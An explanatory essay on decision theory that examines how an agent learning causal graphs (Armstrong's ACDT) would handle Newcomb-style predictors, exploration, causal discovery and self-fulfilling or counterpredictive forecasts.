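One rule gives all three verdicts. The agent first updates on everything it has observed, then intervenes on its decision and recalculates whatever lies downstream, including facts it has already seen. When the hitchhiker considers refusing, he imagines still being in the desert, so he pays. The victim recalculates whether the letter would have come, but the termites aren't downstream of her decision, so their probability stays the same and she keeps her $1,000. The coin in the mugging isn't downstream of anything the agent does, so it stays tails and the agent keeps its $100.

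If the agent intervenes first and then takes its observations into account, two verdicts reverse. The hitchhiker is certainly in town whatever he does, so he keeps his money. The victim certainly has the letter, so she has termites only if she refuses to pay, and she therefore pays. Armstrong doesn't specify the order. A formal version of ACDT would have to, because the graph alone doesn't determine what the agent does.

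The agent also has to learn the right arrows in the causal graph, and the record of its own decisions may mislead it. Suppose termites appear in 1% of months. The agent spends 1,000 months paying whenever it gets a letter and another 1,000 refusing, with termites in 10 months of each period.

| Agent's response to letters | Letters received | Letter months with termites | All months with termites |
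|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | 990 | 0 | 10 of 1,000 |
| Refuses | 10 | 10 | 10 of 1,000 |

If the agent looks only at months when it had a decision to make, paying seems to prevent termites completely. To see that it doesn't, the agent must either include the months without a letter or model how the blackmailer decides when to send one.

The hitchhiker has a similar problem. He decides whether to pay only after a driver has brought him to town, so his record of decisions contains no case in which refusing left him in the desert. He would have to compare periods when he was disposed to pay with periods when he wasn't, which he could do only if he survived them. Armstrong's suggested change from single decisions to policies in counterfactual mugging therefore seems necessary for the hitchhiker too.

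### Learning from others, and from nothing at all

An agent might meet a predictor for the first time after watching it play against other people. In Yudkowsky and Soares's approach, the agent reasons that a predictor which models its decision procedure will foresee its choice as well as theirs. ACDT does not build in this assumption. An ACDT agent must learn from experience that what happens to similar agents is evidence about its own causal graph before it can use their results in place of its own trials.

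Acausal trade is harder still. In acausal trade, agents who never interact each do something for the other because they expect the other to reason in the same way. Armstrong compares it to a Newcomb's problem in which the agent never sees the money and doesn't know whether the predictor exists. The agent can never check for a link, so it could only draw an arrow by generalising from cases it could check. Armstrong leaves open whether an ACDT agent's reluctance to trade acausally is a flaw.

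### Objections to the added arrows

One reader of Armstrong's post didn't see why causal structure should be so flexible and arbitrary, and found it easier to believe in a different decision theory than in a different causal structure. Armstrong thinks agents know about causation only from experience, and that people who often met predictors would have a different idea of what causes what. In reply, he described a world that works like an adventure story, where any minor skill people pick up turns out to be needed later. He suggested that its inhabitants would probably not come up with the usual CDT agent. He also argues that deleting every arrow into the decision is just as arbitrary as adding arrows out of it.

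This supports using the added arrow to predict what will happen, but leaves open whether the arrow represents causation in the ordinary sense. Someone who thinks CDT requires causation in that sense could object that Armstrong is no longer talking about CDT.

The same reader suggested making the agent uncertain about its decision theory instead, and letting it try several until one gave good results. Armstrong agreed that an agent in doubt about the correct theory should take one box. The arithmetic is the same as for the two graphs. If the agent weights the recommendations of EDT and CDT by its probability that each theory is correct, it takes one box when it gives EDT a probability above 1/980.

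But although each match makes the graph with the arrow more likely, no record of matches can settle whether EDT or CDT is correct. The agent could only compare the theories by their payoffs, a test that causal decision theorists reject. The reader also imagined a predictor that pays $1,000 to people who believe that 19 + 2 = 20. An agent that adopted whatever belief paid best would come to believe the false sum. An ACDT agent selects graphs for their accuracy, so it has no reason to adopt a false belief for money.

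Another question was why the agent must play before it learns, since a clever agent could foresee the result. Armstrong accepts that ACDT is slow and suggests improving the prior. The designer could consider what evidence would convince a person that an accurate predictor existed, and give the agent a prior under which the same evidence makes the arrow likely. In the worked example, evidence that raised the odds from one in a million to one in 500 would be enough for the agent to take one box in its first round. However, the designer would then be supplying much of what the agent was supposed to learn.

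Armstrong raised a further worry in reply to a commenter who had been developing a similar approach. In the commenter's approach, the agent learns its whole model from experience. Suppose such an agent has learned that effects normally have physical causes, and then finds that its choice seems to determine what is in a box that someone filled yesterday. It might spend a long time searching for the mechanism. Armstrong thought this wouldn't matter eventually but might be a problem in the medium term, and said it needed testing.

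The commenter replied that surprise would be rational, and that anyone who met such a predictor in real life would suspect a trick. An agent that had learned physics would also know that physical laws already determine its behaviour, so a predictor would be a special case of something familiar.

The search could succeed. Sjölander lists things a predictor might measure, including some that may influence an agent's decision (age, sex and education) and some that may reveal it (eye movements, body language and neural activity). An agent that found such a mechanism would have discovered a common cause of its action and the prediction. It would still have to keep the added arrow, because with the common-cause graph alone it would go back to taking both boxes. The agent also does not need to finish searching before it acts. If it averages over its graphs, it prefers one box after 11 matches, long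 before it can explain them.

### How far the idea has been worked out

ACDT remains a sketch. Armstrong gives no rule for scoring the graphs and no specific prior over them, and he doesn't prove that the agent will converge on the right one. His verdicts are predictions about what an agent would learn, not experimental results. He invited readers to build a neural network that learns to behave like an ACDT agent, but nobody seems to have implemented or formalised ACDT itself since.

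The earlier paper *Choosing with unknown causal information* (2019) studies the more general problem of choosing without knowing the causal graph. It extends a theorem of Pearl's about rational choice with a known causal structure to the case where the structure is unknown. It also defines a version of Nash equilibrium (where no player gains by changing strategy alone) for games in which actions and consequences are causally connected. A theorem like this extension of Pearl's could give a firmer basis to the last step of ACDT, when the agent must act while still unsure of its graph.

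Learning the graph from experiments on a predictor is the harder part. *A Guiding Principle for Causal Decision Problems* (2019) also considers an agent that doesn't know its causal model, but assumes that the model is fixed and that interventions don't change it. ACDT needs a similar assumption, because its agent uses matches from rounds in which it was experimenting to decide what to do after it stops. A predictor that could foresee the agent's deliberate choices but not its random ones would violate this assumption, and the agent would learn the wrong graph from its experiments.

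## What evidence would reveal the predictor

An agent that plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly can explain its winnings with at least three causal graphs. In the no-link graph, nothing connects its action to the prediction. In the arrow graph, the action affects the prediction. In the common-cause graph, the agent's decision procedure affects both. A CDT agent takes one box only if it gives the arrow graph enough weight, so its winnings depend on whether it can use its experience to distinguish the three graphs.

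### A predictor or an empty box?

An agent that always takes both boxes gets $1,000 a round from a perfect predictor, and would get the same if there were no predictor and the opaque box were always empty. The agent's record has probability 1 under both hypotheses, so playing more rounds cannot favour either. An imperfect predictor is no easier to detect. If it is right 99% of the time, the agent finds the million in one round in a hundred, but it would find it just as often if someone filled the box at random in 1% of rounds.

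A habitual two-boxer would learn far more from taking one box once than from another thousand rounds of taking both, which would leave the odds of a predictor unchanged. Suppose the agent takes one box and finds the million. This result has a probability of 0.99 if a predictor foresaw the change and 0.01 if someone fills the box at random, so it multiplies the odds in favour of a predictor by 99. If those odds started at one to a million, two such rounds would be enough to make the agent prefer one box.

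At those starting odds, however, the agent expects to lose about $999 by taking one box, so it won't try unless something makes it explore. An EDT agent that is certain to take both boxes also can't calculate its expected payoff given that it takes one box. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that conditioning on an act with probability zero means dividing zero by zero.

A little uncertainty about its own behaviour may not help the agent. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It keeps going left because it expects that if it went right, it would be insane and things would go badly. One remedy they consider is epsilon-exploration, which makes the agent take every action with some small probability. The agent must not know beforehand when it is about to explore, or it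 could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices.

Estimates about rare choices are also less reliable. An agent estimates the reward from an act by dividing by the probability of taking it, and *Musings on Exploration*, an online post about learning agents, notes that this magnifies small errors. If an agent takes one box in only one round in twenty, the division makes the errors twenty times larger.

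A habitual one-boxer has the opposite problem, because it can't distinguish a predictor from a box that is always full. If the box is always full, taking both boxes would pay $1,000 more, so an agent that leans towards this explanation has a reason to test it by taking both. If there is a perfect predictor instead, one such test costs the agent $999,000.

### Why the record fits two graphs

Varying its choices lets the agent rule out the no-link graph. It doesn't let the agent choose between the arrow graph and the common-cause graph. Suppose the agent takes one box in half of its rounds and the predictor is right 99% of the time. The record then looks like this:

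| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent took one box | 49.5% of rounds | 0.5% |
| Agent took both boxes | 0.5% | 49.5% |

The arrow graph produces these figures if the action sets the prediction with 99% reliability. The common-cause graph produces them if the agent's procedure varies from round to round, the agent always follows it, and the predictor identifies it correctly 99% of the time. More rounds would give the agent more precise percentages, but both graphs would still fit them.

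Methods for inferring causal graphs from data often leave several graphs that fit the data equally well. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) reviews several methods that allow one variable to determine another exactly. These methods can identify only a class of equivalent graphs, and they do not consider hidden common causes. An agent's decision procedure would usually be a hidden common cause.

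Suppose the agent could also observe its own procedure. A third variable often distinguishes between graphs that fit the data on two variables equally well, because different graphs imply different independencies. Two variables are independent if learning one gives no information about the other. In the common-cause graph, the action gives no further information about the prediction once the procedure is known. In the arrow graph, the procedure affects the prediction only through the action, so it gives no further information about the prediction once the action is known.

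A causal graph implies that certain variables are independent, perhaps after conditioning on others. Most methods that infer a graph from independencies in the data assume *faithfulness*, which means that the data contain no independencies except those the graph implies. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists several ways this assumption can fail. For example, two effects may cancel out, or one variable may be a deterministic function of another.

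An agent that always follows its procedure violates faithfulness in the second way. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives an example of a chain of three variables in which the first exactly determines the second. If the arrow graph is true, the decision procedure, the action and the prediction form such a chain. The paper applies the PC algorithm, a standard method that starts by linking every pair of variables and deletes a link when it finds the two variables independent given others.

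Here the procedure and the action can each be inferred from the other, so once one is known, the other adds no information about the prediction. The algorithm therefore deletes both of their links to the prediction. This leaves the prediction connected to nothing, although it matches the action 99% of the time. If the common-cause graph is true instead, the data contain the same two independencies and the algorithm makes the same mistake.

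A perfect predictor makes this worse. The procedure, action and prediction always agree, so each determines the other two, and the tests would justify deleting any of the links between them. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) mentions a milder case in climate data, where measurements from neighbouring grid points are nearly indistinguishable and so almost determine each other. A near-perfect predictor's forecasts would be related to the agent's actions in much the same way.

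A better algorithm for testing independence wouldn't solve the problem. *Factored space models* (2024) argues that when one variable is a function of another, generally no causal graph implies exactly the independencies in the data. Its example is a list of numbers, their average and a noisy measurement of the average. Someone who knows either the list or the average learns nothing more about the measurement from the other.

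An agent that occasionally departs from its procedure gets better evidence. Suppose it slips in 1% of rounds and can tell afterwards which ones. In those rounds, the prediction usually matches the procedure if the common-cause graph is true, and the action if the arrow graph is true. With a 99% accurate predictor, each slip typically changes the odds between the two graphs by a factor of 99. But a thousand rounds contain only about ten slips, and an agent that can't observe its procedure won't know which rounds contained them.

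Intervening is more dependable. *Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (2021) presents ENCO, a method that learns from experiments and doesn't strictly need faithfulness. ENCO worked well on graphs with deterministic variables, but only experiments can identify such variables, because an intervention stops a variable from depending on its usual causes. For an agent that plays against a predictor, the obvious experiment is to choose its action by coin flip.

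### Experiments with a coin the predictor can't foresee

Suppose the agent lets a fair coin decide one round in ten. The predictor always knows the agent's current habit, but it can't foresee which rounds the coin will decide or how it will land. So it fills the opaque box when the agent's habit is to take one box, and leaves it empty when the habit is to take both. The agent keeps each habit for 1,000 rounds, and its average winnings are as follows.

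| Rounds compared | Average from one box | Average from both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Coin rounds, habit of one-boxing | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Coin rounds, habit of two-boxing | $0 | $1,000 |
| All coin rounds | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| All rounds | $950,000 | $51,000 |

A habitual one-boxer that looks at its coin rounds correctly finds that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one in those rounds. But if the agent responds by always taking both, the predictor foresees this and the agent's income falls from about $1,000,000 a round to $1,000. More coin rounds will still show that taking both pays $1,000 more.

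Scientists normally trust the coin rounds and distrust the total, because in ordinary rounds something else may have influenced both the choice and the outcome. Here the agent's habit influenced both. The coin rounds correctly measure the effect of changing one action while the habit stays the same, but when the agent acts on the result it changes the habit, and the coin rounds don't measure the effect of that change.

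The coin also lets the agent identify the graph. The forecasts match its action in every ordinary round but in only half of the coin rounds. The common-cause graph implies this pattern, and the arrow graph does not. A CDT agent that learns this from its coin rounds takes both boxes from then on. Before the experiment, it might have given the arrow enough probability to take only one box, in which case the better evidence leaves it with less money.

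An ACDT agent might avoid this if it distinguished rounds decided by a coin from rounds it decided deliberately. It could then draw an arrow to the prediction from its deliberate choices but not from the coin's. To learn that arrow, it would need to have deliberately chosen each option at some time, so it would have to vary its deliberate choices as well as toss coins.

### When the predictor foresees the coin too

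A predictor can be perfect only if the agent is deterministic or the predictor has access to the random numbers the agent uses to choose. Otherwise the agent will sometimes act differently in situations that look identical to the predictor, and any forecast will be wrong in at least one of them.

The agent can find out what the predictor has access to by randomizing some of its actions. If it lets a fair coin decide its action in a tenth of the rounds, a predictor that can't foresee the flips will be wrong in about half of those rounds, so its long-run accuracy can't exceed 95%. If the agent finds 990 correct predictions in 1,000 rounds, it can be nearly certain that the predictor foresees the flips.

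A predictor could get such access by ordinary means. Many computer programs calculate their "random" numbers from a starting value, and anyone who knows the program and the starting value can calculate them too. Neal suggests that people could randomise in their heads by taking one box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. Few people would know in advance whether the sum is even, but a predictor that could simulate their thoughts in detail might.

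If the predictor foresees the coin, its prediction will match the agent's action in every experiment the agent can perform. In rounds where the coin decides, taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000, just as in ordinary rounds. This result supports the arrow graph, and a CDT agent that believes that graph takes one box.

In the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causation, one variable causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second. If an agent treats its coin as an intervention on its action, the action counts as a cause of the prediction. However, Woodward requires an intervention to influence the second variable only through the first. A predictor that examines the coin itself violates this condition, because the coin then influences the prediction directly, not only through the action. The agent would have to learn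 how the predictor works to find out whether this has happened, because its record of matches would be the same either way.

### Learning from the action the agent intended

An agent may also be able to learn about a hidden common cause from its own inclinations. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) demonstrates this with a dishonest casino. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options, such as slot machines, without knowing what reward each gives. An unobserved confounder is a hidden common cause of the agent's choice and its reward.

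In their example, a casino has two slot machines and has discovered that gamblers' preferences depend on whether they are drunk and whether a machine is blinking. The four combinations are equally common. The casino sets the payout rates to exploit this:

| Gambler and lights | Preferred machine | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, not blinking | 1 | 10% | 50% |
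| Sober, blinking | 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk, not blinking | 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk, blinking | 1 | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their preference win 15% of the time. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%, so inspectors send gamblers to machines at random, and they win exactly 30% of the time. The two machines look equally good in the casino's ordinary records and in the inspectors' trial. Standard bandit algorithms, which try to learn each machine's average payout under random assignment, never did better than guessing.

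The solution is to condition on the action the agent was about to take. For example, a gambler might have a choice of two machines where, whichever one he is about to play, the other wins 45% of the time. An agent can discover this by pausing just before it acts, recording what it intended to do, and sometimes doing something else. It should then choose the action with the best expected result given its intention.

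Bareinboim and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of the casino, each with 1,000 plays. They measured regret, the expected winnings an algorithm loses by not always making the best choice. Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that picks each option with the probability it assigns to that option being best, had an average regret of 150. The regret fell to 11 when the algorithm also took the intention into account, and to less than 1 when it used the casino's ordinary records as well.

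In the second example, gamblers who preferred machine 1 won 40% of the time and those who preferred machine 2 won 15%. Under random assignment, machine 2 was slightly better, winning 37.5% of the time against 35% for machine 1. Neither comparison was a good guide for a particular gambler, because the best choice was again the machine the gambler did not initially prefer.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2024), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three kinds of question, about seeing, doing and imagining. Researchers can answer the first kind by watching gamblers and the second by assigning gamblers to machines at random. An example of the third kind is what a gambler who was about to play one machine would have won on the other. Neither watching nor ordinary randomisation can answer that in general, so the agent has to randomise separately for each intention.

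The same experiment could distinguish two kinds of predictor in Newcomb's problem. The agent forms an intention and then lets a coin choose. The payoffs depend on whether the predictor has detected the intention or foreseen the final action:

| Agent intends | Coin chooses | Payoff if the predictor reads intentions | Payoff if the predictor foresees final actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
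| One box | Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor reads intentions, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever the agent intended, so an agent following the rule from the casino would take both. The agent would do best by intending to take one box and then taking both, but it probably could not keep this up. Once it knows that it always takes both boxes, it no longer seriously intends to take one, and a competent predictor would notice.

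The casino's machines react to drunkenness and blinking lights. Gamblers who learn to go against their preferences are still just as drunk, so the common cause doesn't change. But a predictor's forecast may change as soon as the agent changes how it decides. An agent can therefore learn from the method that its inclinations carry information, but the method's recommendation may stop working once the agent adopts it.

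### When exploring gives the wrong answer

Exploration can also mislead an agent about an option it should avoid. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an exploring agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it.

An agent might benefit from stealing as a rare experiment, because the interviewer may not foresee it or may see no point in punishing a single anomaly. But if the agent concluded that stealing is worthwhile and stole regularly, it would look untrustworthy and lose the job. As in the coin experiments on the predictor, the agent learns what happens when it acts unpredictably and then applies the lesson to predictable behaviour.

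In Troll Bridge, another problem from decision theory, an agent is punished for exploring. The agent can stay where it is, which is worth 0.5, or cross a bridge to something better. *Musings on Exploration* describes a troll that blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because it is exploring, and otherwise leaves it alone.

Suppose a safe crossing is worth 1 and an explosion is worth 0. An agent that starts out too cautious to cross will cross only when it explores, and the bridge will explode every time. It will conclude that crossing is worth 0 and stay put, although it could cross safely by deliberately choosing to. More exploration strengthens the false belief. Thompson sampling has the same weakness, because it also depends on a random step that the troll could target.

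Nozick's rule that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees the agent randomising would mislead a learner in a similar way. Whenever the predictor foresaw that the agent would choose by coin flip, taking one box would pay $0 and taking both would pay $1,000. Deliberately taking one box would still earn the agent $1,000,000, but the agent would never see this in its coin-flip experiments.

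An agent could protect itself by recording whether each action was exploratory and comparing the outcomes of exploratory actions with the rest. This works only if it sometimes takes the same action for ordinary reasons. The cautious agent at the bridge crosses only when exploring, so it has no ordinary crossings to compare with the ones that ended in explosions. Demski and Garrabrant consider the problem unsolved because an agent that doesn't explore has no guarantee of learning what its other options lead to, and an agent that does explore still gets some cases wrong.

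### Judging a predictor by other people's results

An agent that meets a predictor for the first time has no results of its own, but it may have seen others' results. The useful figures for an EDT agent are the predictor's accuracy among people who took one box, *a*, and among people who took both, *b*. If these apply to the agent, they replace the single accuracy *q* in its calculation, and taking one box is better when *a* + *b* is more than 1.001.

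High overall accuracy doesn't show that the agent's choice is evidence of the forecast. If 99% of players take both boxes, a program that forecasts "both" every time is right 99% of the time, but *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, so the choice is no evidence of the forecast. Neal credits the philosopher Isaac Levi with pointing out in 1975 that a high overall success rate needn't mean a high rate for each choice. Neal thinks it natural to require a high rate for each choice in Newcomb's problem, because these rates measure the predictor's skill rather than how common each choice is.

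Accurate figures for each choice can still mislead. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of players belong to a group in which only 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. A predictor that forecasts the commoner choice in each group gets these results:

| Players | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for one-boxers (*a*) | Accuracy for two-boxers (*b*) | *a* + *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
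| Everyone | 87% | 73% | 89% | 1.63 |
| Larger group | 95% | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Smaller group | 55% | 100% | 0% | 1 |

Across the whole population, a player's choice is strong evidence of the forecast, but within either group it is no evidence because everyone in the group gets the same forecast. A player who knows her group and how the predictor treats it already knows what is in the box, so she should take both boxes under EDT as well as CDT.

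Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference-class problem. A person belongs to many groups, and an event may be common in some and rare in others. It isn't obvious which frequency applies to her. In general, she should use everything relevant that she knows about herself, but she may have no records of people who match her in all those respects.

Neal concludes that a player should still accept a published success rate exactly if she has no idea which of the predictor's categories she is in and has no other relevant information. This holds even if she knows how common the categories are and how their members choose.

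If an agent knows her category but not how its members tend to choose, the accuracy she should expect depends on her prior beliefs. Neal calculates several cases with two categories and a published accuracy of 70%. If the categories are equally large and she knows nothing else that distinguishes them, she should still expect 70%. If they contain 80% and 20% of the population, a member of the larger category should expect about 72% and a member of the smaller one about 63%.

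Her private information matters too, even if the predictor doesn't use it. Suppose she has a trait that only a fifth of players share, and she has no idea how it affects people's choices. With two equally large categories, she should expect the predictor to be right about her only 56% of the time. The predictor's record comes mostly from people without the trait, so the predictor could be accurate overall but inaccurate for people like her.

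Strong opinions about how people choose can weaken the evidence much further. In Neal's most extreme case, a player in the smaller category should expect the predictor to be right with probability 0.77 if she takes one box and 0.29 if she takes both. These probabilities sum to 1.06, so EDT still favours one box, but by about $55,000 rather than the $399,000 implied by the published rate.

Neal illustrates the difficulty with a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which a predictor called Cassandra is right 99% of the time. Cassandra asks a student only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, and she is. The student's friends all favour taking both boxes, so she can work out before she chooses that the opaque box is empty. If she had just arrived from a career in military intelligence and didn't know what philosophers think, her choice might be evidence about the forecast. But she might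 also wonder whether Cassandra's record with ordinary philosophy students applies to her.

Such doubts are harder to sustain when the predictor is more accurate. If it is right 90% of the time, a player can imagine that she is in the unusual tenth of people for whom it fails, but if it is right 99.99% of the time, she would have to be one person in ten thousand. A predictor could also make its published accuracy more convincing by keeping its categories secret or making them narrow, so that players have less reason to think they are exceptions.

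An agent may see its choice as evidence of the prediction even when nobody has examined the agent individually. In what Neal calls the impersonal Newcomb problem, the predictor fills everyone's opaque box if most people in the population would take one box, and nobody's if most would take both. Players know that 80% of people would make the same choice, but not which choice. Someone who considers herself typical and starts with even odds should expect her own choice to match the majority with probability 0.8. If she could see other players' results, her choice would no longer be evidence of the prediction. One-boxers and two-boxers would all have found the same thing in the opaque box, so she would already know what was in hers.

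Published records may also be false. To collect the data it needs, Neal's predictor first has to persuade people that it is already accurate, perhaps by bribing others to say that it predicted them correctly. Only later players see a genuine record. Neal also discusses a 1992 experiment in which the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 participants that a program had analysed their earlier answers. Participants could take either an opaque box alone or both that box and another holding 20 points. According to the program's supposed record, 92% of people who took only the opaque box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both. In the experiment, 65% of participants took only the opaque box.

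The prediction program that Shafir and Tversky described to participants did not exist. They later found that a simple rule based on the participants' earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of those who took one box and 71% of those who took both. Neal thinks these figures probably overstate how well the rule would work on new people, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 participants. An agent that plays repeatedly could check a claim about a predictor's accuracy against its own results, but a person who plays once has to decide whether to believe it.

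## Predictions made with knowledge of the action

In the standard Newcomb's problem, the predictor makes its forecast before the agent chooses, so it seems natural to treat the forecast as fixed. When Armstrong introduced his prediction game, he noted that CDT doesn't depend on this order. The predictor may make its forecast after the agent has acted, and may even have seen the action. As long as what it saw doesn't affect the forecast, a CDT agent will treat the forecast as fixed and keep playing.

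A predictor can therefore know exactly what the agent did without the action influencing its forecast. An agent that learns its causal graph has to find out how the predictor makes the forecast, and there are at least four possibilities.

### Four ways to know the action

A *copier* observes the agent's action and then reports it, which is why it is accurate. In Newcomb's problem, it would see the agent's choice and then fill the opaque box or leave it empty before anyone looked inside. The graph has an arrow from the action to the prediction. Because the prediction is an ordinary effect of the action, a CDT agent takes one box.

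An *onlooker* also watches the agent, but then makes its forecast by running a program on a file it compiled about the agent last week. The decision procedure affects both the action and the prediction. The action affects the onlooker's memory, but that memory doesn't affect the prediction, so a CDT agent takes both boxes. The onlooker is accurate because the file reveals how the agent decides. If the agent acted out of character, the onlooker would see this and still issue the wrong forecast.

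A *simulator* runs a copy of the agent's decision procedure before the agent acts. This gives the usual graph of Newcomb's problem, and the simulator is accurate because the copy resembles the original. A CDT agent takes both boxes unless it counts the link between itself and its simulation as causal. Whether that link is causal is disputed.

A *clairvoyant* makes its forecast before the agent acts, but the action causes the forecast, so the causal arrow points back in time. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, distinguishes information *about* the future, which one can derive from the past using the laws of nature, from information *from* the future, which one cannot derive that way and which is like information from a crystal ball. A simulator has the first kind and a clairvoyant has the second. The definition of an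 intervention does not refer to time, so a CDT agent that believes the predictor is a clairvoyant takes one box.

| Predictor | Arrow to the prediction from | Forecast exists before the action | Forecast matches an unforeseeable coin | CDT agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | the action | no | always | one box |
| Onlooker | the decision procedure | no | half the time | both boxes |
| Simulator | the decision procedure | yes | half the time | both boxes |
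| Clairvoyant | the action | yes | always | one box |

An agent that always acts deliberately gets the same record of matches from all four predictors. If it lets a coin choose in some rounds, it can distinguish the copier and the clairvoyant from the other two, unless a simulator has access to whatever determines the coin. To distinguish the predictors further, it would need to know when each forecast was made, for example from a dated and sealed record that it opens after the round. A CDT agent doesn't need this information to choose, because it should take one box with either predictor whose forecasts match the coin and two boxes with either of the others.

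A predictor might also mix these methods, copying the observed action in a fraction r of rounds and relying on its file in the rest. Changing the action alone then changes the forecast only in the copying rounds, so under CDT one-boxing is worth $1,000,000r − $1,000 more than two-boxing. The agent should take one box if the predictor copies in more than one round in a thousand.

A learner would have trouble ruling out a rate this small. At r = 0.001, forecasts match a fair coin 50.05% of the time, compared with 50% at r = 0. If forecasts matched exactly half the time, an agent that started out treating every value of r as equally likely would need about 640,000 coin rounds before its average estimate of r fell below 0.001. An agent that started out giving a 50% chance that the predictor never copies, and spread the other 50% evenly over the values of r, would need about 960 rounds. Until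 its estimate fell that low, each agent would take one box when it chose deliberately.

### Showing the agent its prediction

In all four cases, the agent learns the forecast only after acting. If the predictor in Armstrong's game announced "zero" beforehand, the agent could say "one" and win 3 at once. Only the simulator and the clairvoyant have a forecast early enough to announce it before the agent acts.

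The prediction P and the action A are each either 0 or 1. A perfect prediction requires P = A. If the agent sees the prediction before acting, A also depends on P. A prediction that matches the action the agent takes after seeing it is called a *fixed point*.

| Agent's policy | Equation | Announcements that come true |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | A = 0 | 0 |
| Always 1 | A = 1 | 1 |
| Do what was predicted | A = P | 0 and 1 |
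| Do the opposite | A = 1 − P | none |

Ismael calls a machine with the last policy a counterpredictive device. Her example is a box with a red and a green light that flashes red when given the prediction "green" and green when given the prediction "red". Anyone could build one, and it would work in a world with deterministic physics. This seems to conflict with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1814 claim that an intelligence with complete knowledge of the present state of such a world could calculate its whole future. That intelligence should be able to calculate which light will flash, but any prediction it gives the box will be wrong.

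Ismael resolves the puzzle in two steps. First, determinism doesn't imply that anything inside the world could gather the information Laplace's intelligence needs. In Newtonian physics, no list of past events determines what happens next, because something missing from the list could always interfere. In special relativity, some of the events that determine what happens tomorrow cannot have affected the predictor by today.

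Second, unlimited information about the past wouldn't help, because the announcement is one of the causes of the flash. The predictor would have to forecast its own forecast, and each revision would change the answer. Faster calculation wouldn't help either, although speed does matter in an earlier version by the philosopher Michael Scriven, where nobody tells the device anything and it works out the prediction by simulating the predictor.

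Anyone who keeps their forecast hidden from Ismael's device can easily predict what it will do. A bystander who hears someone else's announcement can also predict which light will flash, and a causal graph with an arrow from the announcement to the flash fully represents what the bystander knows. Only the predictor whose forecast goes into the device has difficulty.

A simulator that had to announce its forecast to such a device would be wrong. A clairvoyant's forecast is caused by the action itself, so it could not be wrong, and something would have to stop the device from working. Ismael compares this to the story of a time traveller who sets out to kill his grandfather. In consistent versions of the story, his gun jams or he slips on a banana peel.

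The obedient policy, A = P, has the opposite problem because it makes every announcement true. Ismael's example is an oracle asked what answer it is about to display. Any answer it gives will be true, so it can choose the one whose effects it prefers. A predictor could similarly build a perfect record by announcing forecasts to an agent that does as it is told. The agent would be wrong to infer from this record that the predictor understands how it decides, because the prediction causes the action, as the agent could discover by disobeying once.

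### When both boxes are transparent

In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see whether the box contains the million before it chooses. MacDermott and colleagues point out that in some versions the predictor fills the box if and only if it predicts that the agent will one-box. An agent that one-boxes exactly when the million is missing would then make every prediction false. Even the purely statistical claim that the predictor is right 99% of the time is false of this agent, so the difficulty isn't specific to causation.

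They discuss two ways to make the problem well defined. Meacham rules out such policies by stipulation. MacDermott and colleagues instead change the question the predictor answers, from what the agent will do to what it would do if it saw a full box. With a perfect predictor, the two versions give these results:

| Agent's policy | Predictor forecasts the action | Predictor forecasts the response to a full box |
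|---|---|---|
| Always one box | full, $1,000,000 | full, $1,000,000 |
| Always both boxes | empty, $1,000 | empty, $1,000 |
| One box if full, both if empty | full, $1,000,000, or empty, $1,000 | full, $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes if full, one if empty | no consistent outcome | empty, $0 |

In the second version, every policy has exactly one outcome. The contrary agent finds an empty box, takes it and gets nothing. The predictor predicted that this agent would take both boxes if it saw the million, and the agent can't contradict that prediction by what it does when the box is empty. For the same reason, an agent that always finds the box empty can never check whether the prediction about it was right.

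MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's decision rule, meaning how the agent would respond to each thing it might see. If the prediction and the decision depend on each other, the graph has a cycle. Making the prediction depend on the decision rule instead avoids this, because the arrows then run from the rule to the prediction and from both of these to the decision.

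Even with this graph, CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes, because the agent has seen the money by the time it chooses. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, agents that always take both boxes win $11,000 on average. Agents win $990,010 on average if they take one box when they see the million and both when they don't.

### Announcing a probability

A predictor can avoid contradicting itself by announcing a probability. Suppose it announces p, its probability that the agent will say "one", and the agent then says "one" with probability 1 − p. The announcement is accurate only if p = 1 − p, so the predictor has to announce 0.5.

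At 0.5 the oracle is *calibrated*, meaning that events happen as often as its probabilities imply. But it can no longer predict what the agent will do. A forecast of "zero" or "one" based on this probability would match the agent's action only half the time, so the agent would soon win Armstrong's game.

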